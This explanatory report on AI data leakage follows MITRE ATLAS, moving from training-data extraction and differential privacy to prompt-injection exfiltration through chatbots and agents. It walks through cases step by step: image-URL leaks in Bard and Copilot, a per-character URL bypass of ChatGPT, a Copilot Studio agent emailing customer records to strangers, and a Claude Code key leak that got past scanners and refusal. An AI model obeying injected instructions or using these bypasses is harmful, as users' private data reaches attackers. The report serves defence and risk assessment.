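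*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning (further training) on other novels. A. Feder Cooper, a co-author of both book studies above, disputes this figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). By Cooper's account, the researchers prompted the models with detailed summaries of short excerpts, collected 100 answers for each, and counted every run of five matching words. For a book of 300 excerpts, that produces 30,000 answers, roughly 100 times the book's length. Some phrases will match by chance, and others may come from the summaries. Cooper accepts that the study also found copied passages hundreds of words long.

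Short matches can be misleading. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the largest OLMo 2 model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.8% of comparable passages that were not in that data, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were lucky guesses. That share does not apply directly to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which used different prompts, but a five-word match is usually even weaker evidence than a ten-token match.

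Membership inference can succeed on text that is very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues used an attack to rank sequences by how likely they were to be in one small model's training data, and 713 of the top 1,000 were. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these.

### Defences

Removing duplicates from the training data is the simplest defence. Duan and colleagues found that membership inference did worse on models trained on deduplicated text. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the trace a paper left grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The attack identified most papers at a 1% false-positive rate once the model had trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. Deduplication does not protect a record that appears only once, and it tends to miss quotations and rewritten versions.

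An output filter compares each reply with protected texts and blocks close matches. Ahmed and colleagues encountered such filters and still recovered long passages. A filter leaves the memorized text in the weights, so it offers no protection once someone else has the weights. It doesn't hide confidence scores, and a blocked reply may confirm that a passage is on the protected list.

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that adding or removing any one record change the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Take as the outcome a model that leads the attacker to say "this record was in the data". If the record was in the data, the probability of that outcome is the attack's true-positive rate, and if it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

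true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. With ε = 7 and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it no longer restricts what an attack can achieve.

To train a model this way, the developer caps how much each record can change the weights at each step and adds random noise. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.3% without privacy, 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5. Language models lose more performance. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights and an ε of at most 2, and reported that it performed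 about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If a phone number appears in 50 documents and each document counts as a record, the effective ε for the phone number is up to 50 times as large, so the developer still has to remove duplicates.

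## Data taken through break-ins, chatbots and agents

An intruder who can reach the file holding a model's weights doesn't need to reconstruct anything from the model's answers. Attackers who target a chatbot or agent usually want the private data it can read rather than the model.

### Ordinary break-ins

AML.T0025, Exfiltration via Cyber Means, covers theft by methods that would work against any company, such as stolen passwords and badly configured servers.

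Clearview AI kept its source code in a password-protected repository, but a configuration mistake let anyone register an account. Researchers from the security company spiderSilk registered one in 2020. According to MITRE, the repository contained working credentials and the keys to cloud storage, which held 70,000 video samples, released and unreleased apps, and access tokens for the company's Slack. The researchers needed no knowledge of machine learning for any of this.

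The attacks on Ray clusters, which do have a step under AML.T0025, exploited a similar weakness. Ray's dashboard accepts connections from any network by default, and its interface for submitting jobs does not check users' identities, so anyone who could connect to a cluster could run code on it. Investigators found several organisations' production workloads on the exposed clusters, along with passwords and keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and the main cloud providers. They also found reverse shells, which are connections that a compromised machine opens to let an intruder control it.

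The intruders could therefore have copied models, but MITRE cites no evidence that they did. Some installed cryptocurrency miners, which suggests they wanted the computing power. None of the six incidents with an Exfiltration step is a confirmed theft of weights from a leading AI company.

Stolen data often leaves by a route that the victim's network has to keep open. In December 2022, the counterfeit PyTorch component collected login keys and the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory, then sent them out as encrypted DNS queries. Computers use DNS queries to look up the addresses of websites, so almost every network lets them through.

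SesameOp, spying malware that Microsoft investigated in 2025, used OpenAI's Assistants API in the same way, both to receive orders and to return encrypted results. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* (2017) describes this method in ATT&CK (C2 stands for command and control). In ATLAS, however, the SesameOp case's only step is under Command and Control, not Exfiltration.

### Why the size of a weight file matters

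A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to copy it is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours
- At 10 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

An owner who caps outbound traffic at the lower speed has days instead of hours to notice the theft. The cap need not hurt the service much if the model produces only text, since 10 megabits per second can carry over a million characters a second.

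A thief can speed up the transfer by storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, or by using several connections at once. A cap on the wired network also doesn't limit data copied to a removable drive or sent over the Bluetooth and mobile-phone links that MITRE lists in ATT&CK.

The lower speed does little to hinder smaller thefts. A thief can still take a 10-megabyte customer list in eight seconds and a password in far less. If the password opens a backup of the weights on another company's servers, the thief can copy the weights from there at full speed.

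Employees can also be tricked into uploading the weights themselves. In a 2023 exercise, a researcher opened accounts in the names of real companies on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Staff thought the accounts were official, asked to join and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and replace. MITRE filed the loss of the models under Impact. The exercise's step under AML.T0025 covers passwords that the researcher could have taken later.

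### What a chatbot can leak

LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) covers memorized training text as well as data from sources connected to the model and from its other users. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model receives the user's question and the documents as one text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from document content. Anyone who can get a document into the collection can therefore include instructions that the model may follow.

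In one exercise, researchers emailed such orders to an assistant that drafts replies. The assistant stored the email automatically. When it later retrieved the email to help with another reply, the orders made it include private email addresses and phone numbers in the draft, along with a copy of the orders. If the recipient used a similar assistant, that assistant could then have passed the orders on, which is why the researchers called the email an AI worm.

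MITRE warns that some agents can read data that their users cannot. An employee might then learn a colleague's salary just by asking the agent, without having to trick it. The remedy is to give an agent no more access than the user it acts for has.

ATLAS has two entries for system prompts. Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) is under Exfiltration and labelled Feasible, while System Prompt (AML.T0069.002) is under Discovery and labelled Demonstrated. The attacker may do the same thing in both cases. MITRE describes the prompt in the Exfiltration entry as valuable intellectual property, and in the Discovery entry as a way to learn what a system can do and get round its safeguards.

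The lower label therefore reflects how MITRE files cases such as the ClawdBot one. It isn't evidence that system prompts are hard to obtain. Anyone assessing the risk should read the two entries together, and developers should assume that users will eventually see their system prompts.

Passwords should not be in a prompt. The researcher who obtained ClawdBot's prompt also found login details for Anthropic, Telegram, Slack and Signal in plain text in the bot's configuration files. These would have been far more useful to a thief than the prompt.

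### Sending data out inside a reply

An attacker who gets a model to retrieve a user's private data still needs a way to receive it if the reply goes to the user. LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) provides one. Many chat programs display images by requesting each one from the address given in the reply. A web address can carry extra text at the end, which the server receives as part of the request. If the attacker's instructions make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with the user's private text, the user's program sends that text to the attacker when it tries to load the image, without the user clicking on anything.

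A browser can refuse to load images from sites that are not on an approved list. Google's chatbot Bard had such a list in 2023, but it included Google's own domains, where anyone can host a small script. A researcher who writes as Embrace the Red put a script there that recorded incoming requests. The researcher then shared a document containing hidden instructions with a user and received the user's conversation. Google fixed the flaw, but Bard could still display images afterwards, so MITRE suggests that Google may have begun filtering data out of the image addresses.

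EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, let an attacker steal data by sending an email that the victim never had to open. Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question and followed its instructions to search the victim's files. The data then left in requests to the attacker's addresses. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt-injection defences, its removal of suspicious links and its list of approved sites. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone used it for a real theft.

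OpenAI tried a different defence and stopped ChatGPT from building or changing web addresses, so that it could not add private text to them. In September 2025 Radware, a security company, bypassed this by supplying a list of finished addresses, one for each character, none of which contained private text on its own. To send the word "cat", ChatGPT opened the addresses for c, a and t in turn, which spelled out the word in the server's log.

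Other versions work only if a person takes some action. In a 2024 exercise on Slack AI, a link disguised as a request to log in again contained the private text, which was sent out only when the victim clicked. The attacker also needed an ordinary account in the victim's workspace.

### Sending data out with an agent's tools

An agent that can send email or edit documents can leak data through those tools, even without a chat window. In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), the stolen data is part of an instruction to a tool, for example as the body of an email.

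Zenity, a security company, tested this in June 2025 on a customer service agent that it had built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making agents. Zenity modelled the agent on one that the consulting firm McKinsey uses. The agent watched an inbox, looked up each customer who wrote in, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that consultant the details. The attack (AML.CS0037) went as follows:

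1. The researchers looked for a support address that an agent might be monitoring.
2. They emailed it instructions to reply to a different address of their choice.
3. A reply arrived there. This told them that an agent was reading the inbox, that incoming email activated it, that it followed strangers' instructions and that it could send email.
4. Further emails revealed that the agent could read a file of customer accounts and retrieve records from Salesforce, the company's customer database.
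5. A final email told the agent to fetch every row of the file and every Salesforce record, and to send the results to the researchers. It did.

No employee of the target company had to open a message or approve anything. Microsoft fixed the problem, and Zenity's emails no longer work, although MITRE warns that others might. No real customers lost data, because Zenity built the agent itself. A company that had given its agent narrower access would have lost less data in such an attack.

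Attackers can also receive stolen data through a service the victim already uses. Researchers at Cato Networks, another security company, used a public help desk to submit a support ticket containing instructions. When an employee used Claude to handle the ticket, Claude collected details of other customers' tickets and posted them as a reply, which the researchers read on the help desk's website.

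The Postmark theft of 2025 is the main real incident for this technique, and it worked without deceiving a model. Postmark is a service that sends email for companies. Agents connect to such services through small programs called MCP servers, which use a common standard for linking models to tools (the Model Context Protocol). Someone unconnected with Postmark published a package called "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public software library, and at first it worked properly. After it passed 1,000 downloads a week, an update blind-copied every email to the thief's address.

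Users who installed the update and kept using the tool sent the thief all their outgoing mail. The agent did what its user wanted and wrote to the right person, so a better-trained model would have made no difference. A filter for hidden instructions would not have helped either, because the attack used none.

In an exercise also from 2025, Invariant Labs used a malicious tool to deceive an agent's model. The tool's description, which an agent reads to learn how to use the tool, contained instructions to fetch the user's passwords and include them in the agent's request to the tool.

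### Cutting a link in the chain

Apart from cases like Postmark, these thefts need an agent that can access private data, read text from strangers and send something out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. MITRE recommends several measures that at least partly do this, and the Zenity exercise shows where each would probably have helped.

| Mitigation | Link it cuts | Likely effect on the Zenity attack |
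|---|---|---|
| AML.M0028, tool permissions | Access to private data | The agent could have read only the records of the customer who wrote in |
| AML.M0029, human approval | The way out | An employee would have seen a customer list going to an unknown address |
| AML.M0030, restricting tools on untrusted data | Strangers' influence over tools | The agent could not have sent email by itself after reading a stranger's message |
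| AML.M0032, separating components | Access to private data and the way out | Limits on tool calls and outside connections would have slowed or blocked the transfer |
| AML.M0033, checking inputs and outputs | Strangers' text and the way out | Software outside the agent could have stopped a message full of customer records |

Tool permissions are the most dependable of these because they don't require anyone to recognise an attack. They limit what a thief can get, but an agent that handles customers' requests still has to read some customers' records.

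Human approval is an effective safeguard only if the person understands the request. In a 2025 exercise on Cursor, a programming tool, the user had to approve the command that sent out the passwords, but the attackers had encoded it to obscure its purpose. In January 2026 a researcher published a harmless but deceptive add-on for ClawdBot. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asked for permission before contacting the researcher's website, whose name closely resembled that of the genuine add-on library. Sixteen people downloaded and ran the add-on within eight hours. Approval would not have helped against Postmark's impostor either if the user saw only the email the agent had written, because the tool added the extra recipient afterwards.

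Restricting a model's tools after it reads untrusted text works only if the restriction lasts as long as that text remains in the model's input. Google's Gemini blocked certain tools only during the conversation turn in which it read untrusted text. Embrace the Red got past this in 2024 with instructions that told Gemini to wait for the user's next message. In 2025, the security company SafeBreach hid similarly delayed instructions in a calendar invitation, and an ordinary reply such as "Thanks" triggered them.

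A more recent case involved gaps in both separation and output checks. Claude Code can run automatically on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and read comments that strangers leave there. Anthropic had isolated the commands the agent ran, but not the tool it used to read files. In 2026 Microsoft's researchers used a comment to make the agent read the key to its owner's Anthropic account with that tool. GitHub scans text for keys, and Claude tends to refuse to reveal them, but leaving out the key's standard opening characters got past both safeguards. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it six days later.

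These cases show that attacks still succeed against current agents, but not how often. A case study usually describes an attack that worked and leaves out the attempts that failed. Zenity, for example, developed an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by trial and error on a separate copy. Some injections fail, such as one in the 2025 Skynet malware that was meant to make AI-based virus scanners report the malware as safe. It had no effect on the models that the security company Check Point tested.

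MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, the technique's page in a separate catalogue of defences called D3FEND, does not yet list any countermeasures. Some developers have begun to assess the risk for themselves. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* applies ATLAS to the personal agent formerly named ClawdBot and rates the danger that remains after existing safeguards:

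| Threat to OpenClaw users | Existing safeguard | Remaining risk | Recommended addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends data to an outside website | Blocks connections to internal networks | High | A list of approved addresses |
| The agent sends data in a message | Controls on outgoing messages | Medium | Confirmation for new recipients |
| An add-on steals passwords | Scans add-ons for suspicious code | Critical | Isolation of add-ons and passwords |

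The website safeguard stops an attacker from using the agent to reach private servers, but the agent can still send data to any address on the public internet. OpenClaw labels all three threats as Collection, although the first two are clear examples of AML.T0086. A company that searched such documents for Exfiltration techniques could miss those two.

The recommended additions would make the agent less useful. An assistant limited to approved websites cannot follow a link to a new one, and an assistant that asks before writing to anyone new cannot handle a stranger's enquiry overnight. A strict rule against using tools after reading untrusted text would have stopped Zenity's customer service agent from working at all, because its job began with an email from outside. MITRE acknowledges that approvals take staff time and suggests matching them to the possible harm, with little oversight for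 minor, repetitive tasks and several approvers for the most serious ones. An agent could then look up a consultant's address by itself but would need permission to email a whole customer database.
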